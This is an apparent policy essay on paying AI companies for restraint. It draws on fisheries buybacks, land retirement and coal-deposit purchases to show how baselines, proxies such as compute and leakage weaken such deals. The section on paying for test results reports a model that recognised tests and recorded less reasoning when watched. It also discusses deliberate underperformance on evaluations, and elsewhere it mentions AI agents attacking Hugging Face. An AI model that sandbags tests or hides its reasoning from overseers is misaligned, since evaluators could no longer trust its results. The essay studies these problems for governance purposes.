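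*Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) uses an economic model to show that buybacks generally harm both fish stocks and the fishery's economic performance if fishers come to expect them. A boat is a risky investment with few uses besides fishing, and an expected buyback makes people more willing to buy one. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and its owner expects to earn $700,000 from fishing. She won't buy it unless she also expects the government to pay her $400,000 for it in a few years. The government then pays to retire a boat she bought only because of the buyback, and the boat catches fish in the meantime.

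Sellers can also use what they already own to pressure a buyer. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016) describes one country that owns a forest it is tempted to cut, and another that would gain more from keeping the forest than the owner would from cutting it. A price between those two values would leave both better off. But if the owner expects to be paid soon, it leaves the forest standing, and the buyer then sees no need to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner has no reason to wait and starts cutting.

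Neither side can settle into a predictable routine, so each keeps the other guessing. A simplified version with a fixed price shows how. Let M be what the owner would earn by cutting now, P the price, V the buyer's loss if the forest disappears, and i the interest rate. The owner is willing to wait only if the chance of a purchase in each short period is high enough, and the buyer is willing to pay only if the chance of cutting is high enough. Both are indifferent when

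purchase rate = i × M ÷ (P − M), and cutting rate = i × P ÷ (V − P).

With M at 40, V at 100, a price halfway between them and interest at 5%, the owner cuts at a rate of about 12% a year and the buyer buys at a rate of about 7%. The forest then has a 36% chance of being bought before it is cut. If V, the buyer's loss, doubles to 200 and the price rises to the new midpoint, that chance falls to 25%. Harstad likewise finds that conservation becomes less likely as it becomes more valuable. Having more potential buyers also makes conservation less likely. If the seller sets the price and both sides are patient, the forest is certain to be cut.

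### Delays that nobody paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 at their own expense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic, as described earlier, moved the start of a large pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027.

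All of this would have counted as restraint against the original schedules, but none of it would have been additional, because the companies had already chosen it. To add anything, a payment would have had to secure more than that. A government could have paid OpenAI to keep its largest run on hold into September, or Anthropic to wait until March. It could also have paid them to stop work they had left running, or to let inspectors see their plans, which outsiders could not otherwise check.

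Paying only for the extra weeks gives companies a reason to understate how long they already plan to wait. A company that privately wants a six-week delay, and expects the government to pay for any extension, would gain by announcing a two-week delay and selling the other four weeks. The government would see the company agree to triple its delay, but the company would have waited six weeks without the payment.

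An announced scheme would also change what companies have reason to say in public. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him the same day, according to Holland & Knight. A chief executive hoping to sell restraint would be unwise to make such a call, because the buyer would learn that he already wants to hold back. He would do better to promise to train the largest model he can as soon as he can, just as the forest's owner in Harstad's account has to keep the forest in danger to be paid for conserving it.

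Talk of this kind costs a company little, but it is weak evidence, and a government could ignore it. Real spending is more persuasive and more harmful. Suppose a government announces that from 2028 it will pay $5,000 a year for each chip by which a company reduces its capabilities R&D below its 2027 level. Running one more chip in 2027 costs $10,000 and produces research worth $8,000 to the company. Without the scheme, the company would not run that chip. With the scheme, running it loses the company $2,000 in 2027 but earns it an extra $5,000 in every later year that it accepts the payment. These figures are invented, but a company would make the same comparison with real ones.

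Long-term contracts for compute raise the same problem as fishing boats. If a company expected a government to cover these contracts in a slowdown, signing more of them would be less risky. The industry would then build more data centres, and the next slowdown would cost more.

This may not matter much if the payments are small. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from being first already has reasons to race, and it will not change its plans for a modest subsidy. But a small payment would probably not persuade it to stop, either. An offer on the scale of the $17.9 billion estimated earlier could well affect what a company builds and what it says about its plans.

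### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to set the baseline using data from before anyone had heard of the scheme. Munnings and colleagues recommend this for new emissions projects. In AI, an old baseline soon stops being useful because the industry grows so quickly. If a company used 100,000 chips for research in 2025 and its use tripled every year, it would want 900,000 in 2027. With a 2025 baseline, it would have to give up 800,000 chips before it earned anything. The payer could raise the baseline each year, but it would have to forecast the growth rate, and the company would argue for a high one.

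A recent baseline would instead penalize voluntary restraint. If the government counted the compute that companies used in late 2026, a company that had delayed a training run would receive a lower baseline than one that had carried on. Companies that expected such a scheme would avoid slowing down voluntarily before it began. The government could promise to treat voluntary pauses as though the work had gone ahead, but it would then need to know how much work each company had really planned.

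An independent body, rather than the sellers, could set the baselines. Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for the refrigerant factories, and West and colleagues suggest that government agencies set forest baselines for whole regions. This removes the sellers' direct influence, but they could still lobby. A common baseline works best when the sellers are alike. A single compute baseline for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would overpay the company that planned to use the least and might not attract the one that planned to use the most.

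The payer could also wait and compare the seller with similar companies that received no payment, as West and colleagues did with forests. Germany's revised deal with LEAG takes a cautious step in this direction by tying part of the compensation to whether the closed lignite plants would have been profitable. For AI, the only close comparison is a rival, and the payment may change what the rival does. If Anthropic accepted money to slow down, comparing it with OpenAI would overstate the payment's effect if OpenAI sped up to take Anthropic's customers, and understate it if OpenAI slowed down because it felt less pressure.

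Excluding newcomers from payment stops companies from entering an industry just to be paid to leave it. The Clean Development Mechanism did this by admitting only refrigerant factories that had operated for at least three years in the baseline period. The rule appears to have worked, but factories built later had no reward for destroying their waste gas. A similar rule in AI would leave new developers free to train whatever they liked while established ones held back.

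A government could avoid much of the problem once by making an unannounced offer with a short deadline and a baseline drawn from existing records, which would leave companies no time to inflate the baseline. But large payments need approval from Congress, which rarely acts in secret, and after the first purchase every company would prepare for the next. A promise never to pay again would not be very convincing, because the reason for the first payment might well return.

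The most direct way to prevent baseline inflation is a charge. In the earlier example, the factory emitted 12 units instead of 10 because each extra unit this year was worth 4 next year. A charge of 4 a unit this year would cancel that gain, and the factory would go back to emitting 10. Clark, Munro and their colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fishing. Their paper *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* finds that tradable rights for fishers to a share of the catch would not fully remove the harm from expected buybacks, and suggests combining such rights with taxes. A government able to charge AI developers for compute could slow them without paying them, so its main reason for adding a payment would be to make the charge acceptable to the companies and to Congress.

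## Measuring restraint that is hard to observe

A payer that has settled on a fair baseline must still find out what the seller does. Outsiders cannot see how fast an AI company's models are improving, so a payer would have to measure something else. Governments have faced the same problem when paying fishers to catch less.

### Fewer boats, more fishing

A government that wants less fishing often buys boats or licences, because they are easy to count. In August 2021 a Dutch scheme bought out 19 of the 89 licences for catching shrimp in the Wadden Sea, a shallow tidal sea on the country's northern coast. Hamon, Giesbers and colleagues (2023), in *Decommissioning of Wadden Sea shrimp fishing licences*, compared the following year with the average of the four years before:

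| | Before (yearly average) | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active boats | 85 | 68 | −20% |
| Fishing days per boat | 37 | 47 | +27% |
| Total fishing days | 3,160 | 3,215 | +2% |
| Shrimp landed (tonnes) | 4,777 | 4,255 | −11% |
| Value of the catch | €14.8 million | €16.3 million | +10% |

After the buyout there were a fifth fewer boats but slightly more fishing. The 27% figure overstates how much harder the remaining owners worked, because the boats that left had fished an average of only 31 days a year. The remaining boats fished about 12% more days than they had before, and 65% of them increased their activity. Six of the 19 licences bought out had been inactive in the Wadden Sea since 2020, so removing them hardly reduced fishing there.

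The buyout may not have caused the extra fishing, since shrimp also sold for about 24% more per tonne than before. A statistical model by Hamon and colleagues, which accounts for prices, fuel costs, seasons and boat type, predicts that fishing effort would not have been significantly different without the buyout. On this evidence, the scheme neither drove the remaining boats to fish more nor reduced fishing in its first year. It did reduce how much fishing was possible in later years, because 70 licences cannot support 85 boats. Fishers told the researchers that another round would have a much larger effect, because the less active boats had already left.

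Measuring the catch instead might have misled a payer into declaring success. The catch fell by 11%, but shrimp were also harder to find that year. The catch per fishing day fell by 22% across the whole Dutch shrimp fishery, so the smaller catch was not evidence that anyone had held back.

Between 1995 and 1998, the United States government spent $24.4 million on 79 New England boats that had caught about 19% of the region's groundfish, such as cod and haddock. According to *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, the fishery had 1,763 permits in 1996, and about half of the permit holders caught little or nothing. The government left those holders' permits in place, and by the time of the report, 62 previously idle boats were fishing again.

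The share of the benefit that had been lost depended on how it was measured. In 1998 the 62 boats caught about 1.5 million pounds of groundfish, a tenth of what the purchased boats had caught in 1996. But they had more than two-thirds of the purchased boats' capacity, judged by length, tonnage and engine power. Some sellers had also used the government's money to buy other boats and return to the fishery. Eight of those boats caught 0.8 million pounds in 1996 under their previous owners and 1.5 million pounds in 1998 under the new ones.

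Even if no boats return, the remaining ones can become more powerful. In the Chinese fishing city of Zhoushan, the number of boats fell by 14.9% between 2007 and 2016 while their total horsepower rose by 17.5%, according to the *Joint assessment report of the effectiveness of buy back scheme of China* (2020). The average boat therefore had about 38% more power. The buyback scheme it describes pays owners a national subsidy of 5,000 yuan per kilowatt of engine power. Engine power is a better proxy for how much a fleet can catch than the number of boats, but an owner can still fit better nets or stay at sea longer.

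Economists call this gradual rise in each boat's fishing power effort creep. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warns that it is likely to erode the gains from a buyback unless the government also manages the fishery in other ways. Punt and Dichmont, who studied prawn fishing in northern Australia, describe a related criticism that buybacks tend to remove the least efficient boats first, so a fleet's fishing power falls by less than its number of boats. The remaining boats may also catch more because the water is less crowded.

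### Why activity moves to what nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem, using the case of employees, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A teacher prepares pupils for tests and also teaches them to think for themselves, but a school can measure only the test scores. If the school pays for scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on everything else. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when two tasks compete for the same time, a higher reward for the measured one reduces effort on the other. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the school is better off paying a flat salary.

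A restraint payment has the same problem in reverse. Paying the seller to do less of a measured activity gives the seller a reason to do more of an unmeasured one.

Suppose an AI company can make progress through large training runs, x, which a payer can measure, and through better methods, y, which it cannot. Each unit of progress is worth 12 to the company, so it chooses x and y to maximise

12(x + y) − ½x² − ½y² − kxy.

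The squared terms make each extra unit cost more than the last. The final term means the two activities compete for the same staff and chips, and k measures how strongly they compete. If k is 0.5, the company chooses 8 units of each, for a total of 16.

The payer now offers 3 for every unit by which x falls below 8. The company cuts x to 4 but raises y to 10. Measured activity has halved, while total progress has fallen only from 16 to 14. The payer has spent 12 to prevent 2 units of progress, so each unit has cost 6 instead of 3. In this model,

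real restraint = (1 − k) × measured restraint.

If k is close to 1, the payer gets almost nothing for its money. If k is negative, because the two activities help each other, the payer gets more restraint than it measures.

Nobody has measured k for an AI company, and there are reasons to expect either sign. A developer controls both its training runs and its work on methods, so it can move engineers from a postponed run to improving methods within days. In a fishing fleet with many owners, by contrast, the owner who takes the money is usually not the one who fishes harder. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so cutting compute can slow the improvement of methods as well. The sign of k depends on which compute the payer restricts, because a company that gives up only its large training runs keeps the chips it needs for experiments.

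Holmström and Milgrom also pointed out that a payer can encourage one activity by reducing the reward for a competing one, instead of rewarding the first more. In the Bering Sea pollock fishery off Alaska, for example, Congress required the government in 1998 to spend $90.2 million buying 9 of the 30 factory trawlers, large boats that process fish on board. The same law barred new trawlers and encouraged the owners of the other 21 to form a cooperative that guaranteed each member a share of the catch. With their shares guaranteed, owners gained nothing by racing each other for fish, and GAO reports that the cooperative voluntarily withdrew four more boats.

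A charge can also weaken the incentive to catch more fish. According to *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017), a 2003 buyback removed 91 boats from the Pacific groundfish trawl fishery and two related fisheries. It was funded by $10 million of public money and a $36 million loan, which the remaining fleet was to repay over 30 years through fees on its landings. Such a fee makes each extra fish slightly less profitable. Both remedies depend on someone weighing the catch when a boat returns to port, and there is no equivalent point at which to measure AI progress.

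### Compute as the proxy

Most proposals for measuring AI development rely on compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is quantifiable and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. A payer would therefore have few companies to inspect and could measure the compute at each.

Company accounts already show roughly where compute spending goes. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

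A payer could not safely base a contract on these figures. They are in dollars, so a company that negotiated cheaper chips for research would appear to be doing less research. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD and does not publish the mix. The two-thirds also includes both work that a payer would want to stop and work it would want to continue, such as safety research. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

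### Counting and auditing chip-hours

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project have designed a more detailed count, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. The company first logs every job its chips run and how many chip-hours the job takes (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the company also logs who ran the job, which code and data it used, and which other jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log includes which model answered and whether the company later used the exchange for training. The company keeps the text of the exchange only if its agreement with the customer allows it.

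The company then converts these hours to a common unit, such as an hour on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, because newer chips can do far more in an hour. The conversion rate can change research's measured share of compute. Suppose a company uses new chips for 1,000 hours of research and H100s for 1,000 hours of serving customers. If a new chip counts as three H100s, research takes 75% of the compute. If it counts as two, research takes 67%. A new chip might be three times as fast as an H100 at training but only twice as fast at answering customers, in which case no single rate is right. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish the rates they use.

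Next, AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities R&D precisely, but they argue that the exact boundary is not very important as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with the compute classified as everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new equipment not yet in use.

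The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it has classed as something other than capabilities R&D. Each project's chance of being sampled is proportional to the compute it uses.

This kind of sampling is good at finding large errors. If a tenth of the compute in that group belonged to capabilities R&D, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%, though a new sample every two weeks would soon raise it. These odds assume that the project descriptions are accurate and that a reader can tell from them whether a project advances capabilities.

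Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides this into two jobs. The auditor has to confirm that the chips it can inspect are doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using chips the auditor does not know about. The second job is harder because the company's own records cannot prove that no other chips are in use.

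Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies could still use outside compute or misclassify their work. They propose publishing the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, and they expect chief executives and boards would then check their own companies carefully for fear of signing something untrue. Even so, employees could mislead their managers. A restraint payment would add to the pressure to underreport, because a company would earn money for every hour of research it left out of the count.

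Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a developer paid to keep capabilities R&D at 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more research compute than the payer had agreed to. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. The 6% is Larsen and Dean's own estimate for a scheme they published only in November 2026.

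A payer would also have to decide how much to rely on people and how much on equipment. The AI Futures Project would give auditors nearly the same access as trusted employees. It suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. IFP would rely more on technology that is not yet finished. It wants the government and industry to build test facilities for verification hardware, and then a data centre where outsiders could verify every use. Auditors could start sooner, but equipment would be harder to fool and would expose fewer of a company's secrets.

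### How a fixed cap loosens

Even a perfect count would become less useful each year, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. This is the AI equivalent of effort creep. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a company limited to 90,000 chips can do after one year what would once have taken 270,000, and after two years what would have taken 810,000. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap of C chips permits as much after t years as

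C × gᵗ

chips would have permitted at the start. To hold research at its original level, the payer would have to keep lowering the cap to C ÷ gᵗ.

Estimates of g vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The gain of about 3.5 times a year cited earlier is equivalent to halving about every seven months, which is inside that interval.

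| Rate of improvement | Equivalent size of the cap after one year | After two years | Monthly cut needed to hold the cap steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 4.8% |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 8.3% |
| 3.5 times a year | 3.5 times | 12 times | 9.9% |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 12.9% |

If a payer tightened its cap to match the eight-month rate but the five-month rate were correct, the cap would allow 3.5 times as much as intended after two years. This uncertainty is larger than the likely error in an audit. At a threefold yearly gain, a cap loosens by 40% in less than four months, which is as much as the worst reading of Larsen and Dean's 6%.

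The table may exaggerate how fast a cap would loosen. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the past gain came from improvements that help more as models get larger. A company that had to keep its models the same size would benefit less from them. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute for experiments, and a cap that covered those experiments should slow the rate of improvement.

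A limit on training runs alone would have no such effect. Researchers would keep improving their methods, creating what Lifland calls a "software overhang", a stock of unused progress. Other countries could steal these methods in the meantime, and capabilities could jump when training resumed. In terms of the earlier model, k is high when the payer restricts only training and lower when it restricts research as a whole.

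Some improvement would continue even if companies had to spend all their compute on outside customers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that human researchers would still find more efficient ways to run existing models and that companies might generate training data to use after the rule ended.

Legal thresholds have the same weakness as caps. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The forum post *Beyond the threshold* argues that models may become just as risky without crossing that line, through better design or by using more compute when they answer a question. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations could match one trained at the threshold two years earlier. A regulator may take years to revise a rule, whereas a contract can schedule reductions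 from the start, but the payer would still have to guess correctly how fast the cap should fall.

A limit on compute may also slow progress most at a less useful time. If a company holds constant the share of its compute used for research, the AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come while the company's models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and capable models can help with safety research. A payer that offered the same price for every chip-hour would therefore spend much of its money on the less valuable months.

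### Paying for test results

A government could avoid some of these problems by paying for results. It might contract to pay a developer as long as none of the developer's models, including those used only internally, scored above an agreed level. Efficiency gains would then count against the developer, and so would progress made using hidden chips once it appeared in a model that testers could examine.

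The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adding private questions that companies cannot practise for. Independent testers would need access to internal models. To check whether a model was deliberately underperforming, they could train it further on the tested tasks and see whether hidden ability emerged. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

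Models can complicate testing without any help from their developer. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could recognise a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers were studying the model's safety, and their finding does not show that Astra hid any abilities. But a model that recognises a test could deliberately do worse on it, and a developer paid for low scores would have little reason to investigate.

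Test scores also expose the seller to luck, because developers cannot predict exactly how capable a new model will be. Suppose holding back costs a company $900 million, and there is a 20% chance that its next model will accidentally exceed the limit and forfeit the payment. The payer would have to offer $1.125 billion for the company to break even on average ($900 million ÷ 0.8), and more if the company disliked the risk. After an accidental breach, the company would also have no financial reason to keep holding back. The payer could reduce both problems by lowering the payment gradually as the score rises, instead of ending it at a single limit.

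A model's test score does not show what methods a company has discovered but not yet used. Two developers could have equally capable models even if one had done an extra year of research and was ready to train something far better. Counting compute would reveal some of that research, which testing the current models would miss.

### Paying for release dates

The release date is the easiest of these measures to verify, but it is the furthest from what the payer wants because research can continue inside the company.

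Paying for later releases would also widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones the public can use. IFP warns that a wide gap could give a leading company a large economic advantage, or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

The rule described earlier, which lets a company do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months before, would tend to narrow the gap, because the public could use a new model before the company's own researchers did. But compliance would be harder to check than a release date. Lifland explains that an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running a newer model, and that the company was not doing its research through models it had released to customers or through a rival's models. Those checks would require the same compute records as a cap.

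### Paying for lower risk

All of these measures are stand-ins for danger, which is what most supporters of pacing care about. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and require the company to keep that risk below a limit, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A payment based on this estimate, unlike a payment for unused compute, would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design.

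Nobody can check such an estimate against experience. An auditor who miscounts chips can recount them, but two assessors who put the monthly risk at 0.5% and 2% may have no way to settle which is right. With billions of dollars depending on the answer, the company would press for the lower figure. The AI Futures Project recognises that companies would pressure assessors, and it considers compute limits less vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

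Its more immediate proposal is for the government to limit how companies use their compute and adjust the limits according to tests of what their models can do. In a restraint contract, the payer could lower the compute cap whenever models improved faster than planned on the tests. This would correct for efficiency gains without requiring anyone to forecast them, but it would also penalise a company for revealing them. A developer that found a way to get twice as much from its chips could lose half its allowance if it used the method. It would do better to wait until the contract ended, and the payer could not tell from the chip count or the test scores that the method existed.

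## When the activity moves elsewhere

Leakage, where the activity moves elsewhere, can cancel the effect of a payment even when the seller keeps every promise in the contract. An auditor could count every chip a developer owns and still miss work that the developer had sent to a contractor or that a rival had taken over.

When a government pays someone to stop an activity, the activity can leak elsewhere in three ways. Suppose a government pays a wheat farmer to leave a field unplanted. She may plough up a pasture she owns and sow wheat there instead. Her neighbour may hire the tractor she no longer needs and plant more. And if thousands of farmers take the money, wheat becomes scarcer, its price rises, and people in other states or countries start growing it. The government's contract with her can forbid ploughing the pasture, but it cannot stop her neighbour from planting more or keep the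 price of wheat from rising.

Leakage through prices depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond. If a 1% price rise leads other growers to produce s% more and buyers to buy d% less, and the paid farmers are a small part of the market, then roughly

leakage = s ÷ (s + d).

If s is 0.2 and d is 0.3, other growers replace 40% of the missing wheat and buyers go without the rest. Leakage is low when other producers cannot easily expand production.

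### The land that farmers ploughed instead

In the early 2000s the Conservation Reserve Program paid American farmers about $2 billion a year to retire cropland, under contracts of 10 to 15 years. *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu, 2000) estimated that for every 100 acres the program retired in the central United States, farmers ploughed up 20 acres that had not been cropland. The new cropland cancelled 9% of the program's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. Both figures are below 20%, presumably because the newly ploughed land eroded less easily than the land in the program.

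Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation*, repeated Wu's analysis and disputed its result. Land that is barely worth farming tends to go in and out of cultivation whatever the government does, and its owners are also the most likely to enrol. A district with a lot of such land will have both high enrolment and a lot of new ploughing, even if neither caused the other. After correcting for this and other problems, they found "no convincing evidence of slippage". They added that Wu's data could not reveal leakage through prices. A higher wheat price reaches every district at about the same time, so comparing districts does not reveal its effect.

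Wu (2005) replied that the program's rules and data contradicted Roberts and Bucholtz's central point, and that statistical tests supported him. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) answered that the tests were uninformative because they relied on how erodible the soil was, and erodible soil probably differs from other soil in further ways that affect ploughing.

In *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, Fleming (2010) used satellite images to compare land cover in 1992 and 2001 across 1,053 counties in the same part of the country. He found a lower figure of about 4 acres of new cropland for every 100 acres enrolled, or 3 after allowing for the tendency of neighbouring counties to change together. Most of the new cropland had been grassland, which is cheap to plough. To answer the objection about cause and effect, he used enrolment from two years before the period began. This helps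 only a little, since land that was barely worth farming in 1990 was probably still barely worth farming in 1992.

Studies of a single route give higher numbers. Uchida (2011), in *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, followed individual farms and found that owners who enrolled only part of their land converted, on average, a quarter of their uncultivated land to crops because of the program. Carey, in *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects*, estimated that leakage through wheat prices was 8% to 23% between 1980 and 1993. Fleming's method would miss most of that, so his 3% or 4% is probably too low as a total. This evidence suggests that leakage from the program was real but modest, though nobody has measured all of it at once.

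### Dutch farmers who may not start again

The Netherlands has tried to close two of the three routes by contract. Ammonia from manure adds nitrogen to the soil of its nature reserves and harms the plants there, so since June 2023 the government has paid livestock farmers to shut down. According to *Landelijke beëindigingsregeling veehouderij plus* (2024), it set aside €500 million for a general scheme, the Lbv, and €975 million for the Lbv-plus, which covers the farms that harm reserves most.

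A farmer who takes the money must have the site's environmental permits withdrawn or adjusted, according to the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2024). VNG's guide for local councils, *Handreiking voor gemeenten beëindigingsregelingen veehouderij en aanpak piekbelasting* (2023), says that the farmer also may not start again with the same category of animal anywhere in Europe, and that any new business on the old site may emit at most 15% of the nitrogen the existing permit allowed.

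Those conditions bind only the farmer. To stop neighbours from expanding in his place, the government also pays him for his production rights and permanently cancels them. Dutch farmers need these rights to keep dairy cows, pigs or poultry, and the total number of rights limits the national herd. If a departing farmer could sell his rights to a neighbour, production could move to the neighbour's farm. The scheme does not address displacement through prices, so if Dutch milk became scarcer and more expensive, German farmers could still produce more.

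The ban on restarting has a gap, because a farmer who closes a pig farm may open a farm elsewhere with a different kind of animal. When senators asked about this, the government replied that the cancelled production rights are gone permanently and that the country has little room for entirely new livestock farms, according to a memo by the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Agro. That answer is reasonable for the Netherlands, but it is less reassuring if the new farm is in another country.

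Enforcement is easy at the old site because a barn that is still standing, like a new house on protected farmland, is hard to hide. Local councils have 28 months from the signing of the agreement to change the zoning and make sure the barns come down. The promise not to restart elsewhere in Europe must be harder to police, since a Dutch council has no inspectors in Poland.

By October 2026, 920 sites in these schemes and a smaller one for other animals had no livestock left, according to *Deelname aan Lbv* (2026) in the farming newspaper Nieuwe Oogst. More than 10,000 farms had been in scope. Farmers can withdraw even after receiving an advance. Those who did so in 2026 repaid €31.6 million. An adviser quoted in Nieuwe Oogst's *Veehouders die afhaken bij Lbv storten 31,6 miljoen euro terug* (2026) estimated that there were 20 to 25 of them, or an average of €1.3 million to €1.6 million each.

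A new scheme with a budget of €715 million opens in January 2027, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Nieuwe stoppersregeling krijgt budget van 715 miljoen euro* (2026). Under the draft terms in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet wil nieuwe vrijwillige beëindigingsregeling voor veehouders* (2026), farmers within a kilometre of an overloaded reserve would receive 110% of the lost value of their barns, and others would receive 100%. The scheme will also forbid participating farmers from restarting, in line with European state aid rules.

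The same government also pays some farmers to move. VNG's *Informatiedocument Landelijke verplaatsingsregeling veehouderijen met piekbelasting (Lvvp)* (2025) describes a relocation scheme under which a farm can reopen elsewhere in the Netherlands or in another EU country. Moving the cows away from a reserve achieves much of what the payer wants, because nitrogen does most of its damage near the farm. But most of the dangers that worry supporters of pacing do not depend on where a company trains its model, so a payer for AI restraint could not count relocation as success.

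### Buying the coal itself

Contracts with sellers do not stop price changes from moving the activity elsewhere. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), Harstad, the economist who later modelled conservation as a hostage problem, considered a group of countries that want to limit climate change while others do not. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and the others burn more, and if it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. To prevent both, he proposed that the group buy coal deposits in the other countries and leave them in the ground.

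The group needs to buy only the deposits that cost about as much to mine as the coal sells for. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne, and a country outside the group has three deposits that cost $30, $55 and $65 a tonne to mine. It mines the first two. If the group then closes some of its own mines and the price rises to $70, the $65 deposit opens too. To prevent this, the group could first buy the $55 and $65 deposits. Even if their owners expect a price of $70, they would give up a profit of only $15 and $5 a tonne. The owner of the $30 deposit will mine it at full capacity at either price. Foreign mining therefore no longer responds to the price, so s is zero in the formula s ÷ (s + d).

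In Harstad's model, once countries can trade deposits freely, the group gets the best possible outcome without taxing or regulating anyone else's coal. This result depends on sellers honoring the sale, since a later government could take the deposit back. His hostage model also gives a reason to doubt that such sales would happen promptly.

The idea works because nobody can make another coal deposit, whereas AI capacity can be replaced. If a government bought 100,000 chips and destroyed them, the manufacturer could make 100,000 more, and the purchase would have raised the price, giving it more reason to. The AI equivalent of a barely profitable deposit is a weak developer that would become viable if the leaders held back. A government could buy such a company cheaply but could not easily stop its founders from starting another.

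Chip factories are the closest thing AI has to a deposit. A few facilities make virtually all advanced AI chips, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. A payer that bought those factories' capacity could therefore limit supply for some years. But better AI methods would erode that limit, as they would a cap on compute, and Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains as high as sixtyfold a year.

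A government could create an artificial deposit by law, as the Dutch did with production rights. If a fixed number of permits covered all large-scale AI training, buying and cancelling one would permanently remove the training it allowed, and no newcomer could replace it. But the government would first have to pass a law limiting training, and it could then slow development simply by issuing fewer permits.

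### How much restraint is left

Leakage and additionality together determine what a payer gets for its money:

effective restraint = contracted restraint × additional share × (1 − leakage).

Suppose a government pays $1 million each for 100 units of restraint, and 70 of them are additional. If 40% of the activity prevented by those 70 units moves elsewhere, that offsets 28 of them and leaves 42. The government has then spent $100 million on 42 effective units, or about $2.4 million each. Leakage applies only to the additional units because the other 30 cover activity the sellers never planned, so forgoing it creates no unmet demand for others to supply.

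Small differences in each share can change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 acres enter the Conservation Reserve Program. Hellerstein, in *USDA Land Retirement Programs*, cites an estimate that 8 of them would have left production anyway. If Wu is right that farmers ploughed 20 acres in response, the net reduction in cropland is 72 acres. Rosenberg and Pratt (2024), in *Land use impacts of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that an extra 100 acres replaced only 30 acres of cropland, because much of the land would have been grass or idle anyway. Subtracting Fleming's 3 acres leaves 27. Each acre of cropland removed would cost 1.4 times the contract price in the first case and 3.7 times in the second. The estimates come from different periods, so they cannot settle the program's true effect, but they show that a program with low leakage can still remove little cropland if few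 of the acres are additional.

The formula also treats all activity as equally harmful. If 40% of the research a developer gives up moves to a company that is twice as dangerous per unit of research, 80% of the avoided harm reappears, and the 100 contracted units are worth only 14. If the new company is three times as dangerous, the payment increases total harm.

### When researchers leave

Researchers are the easiest part of an AI company to move. If a developer accepted money to cut its capabilities research, its staff could take what they know to a competitor still doing that research. Barnett points out that tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

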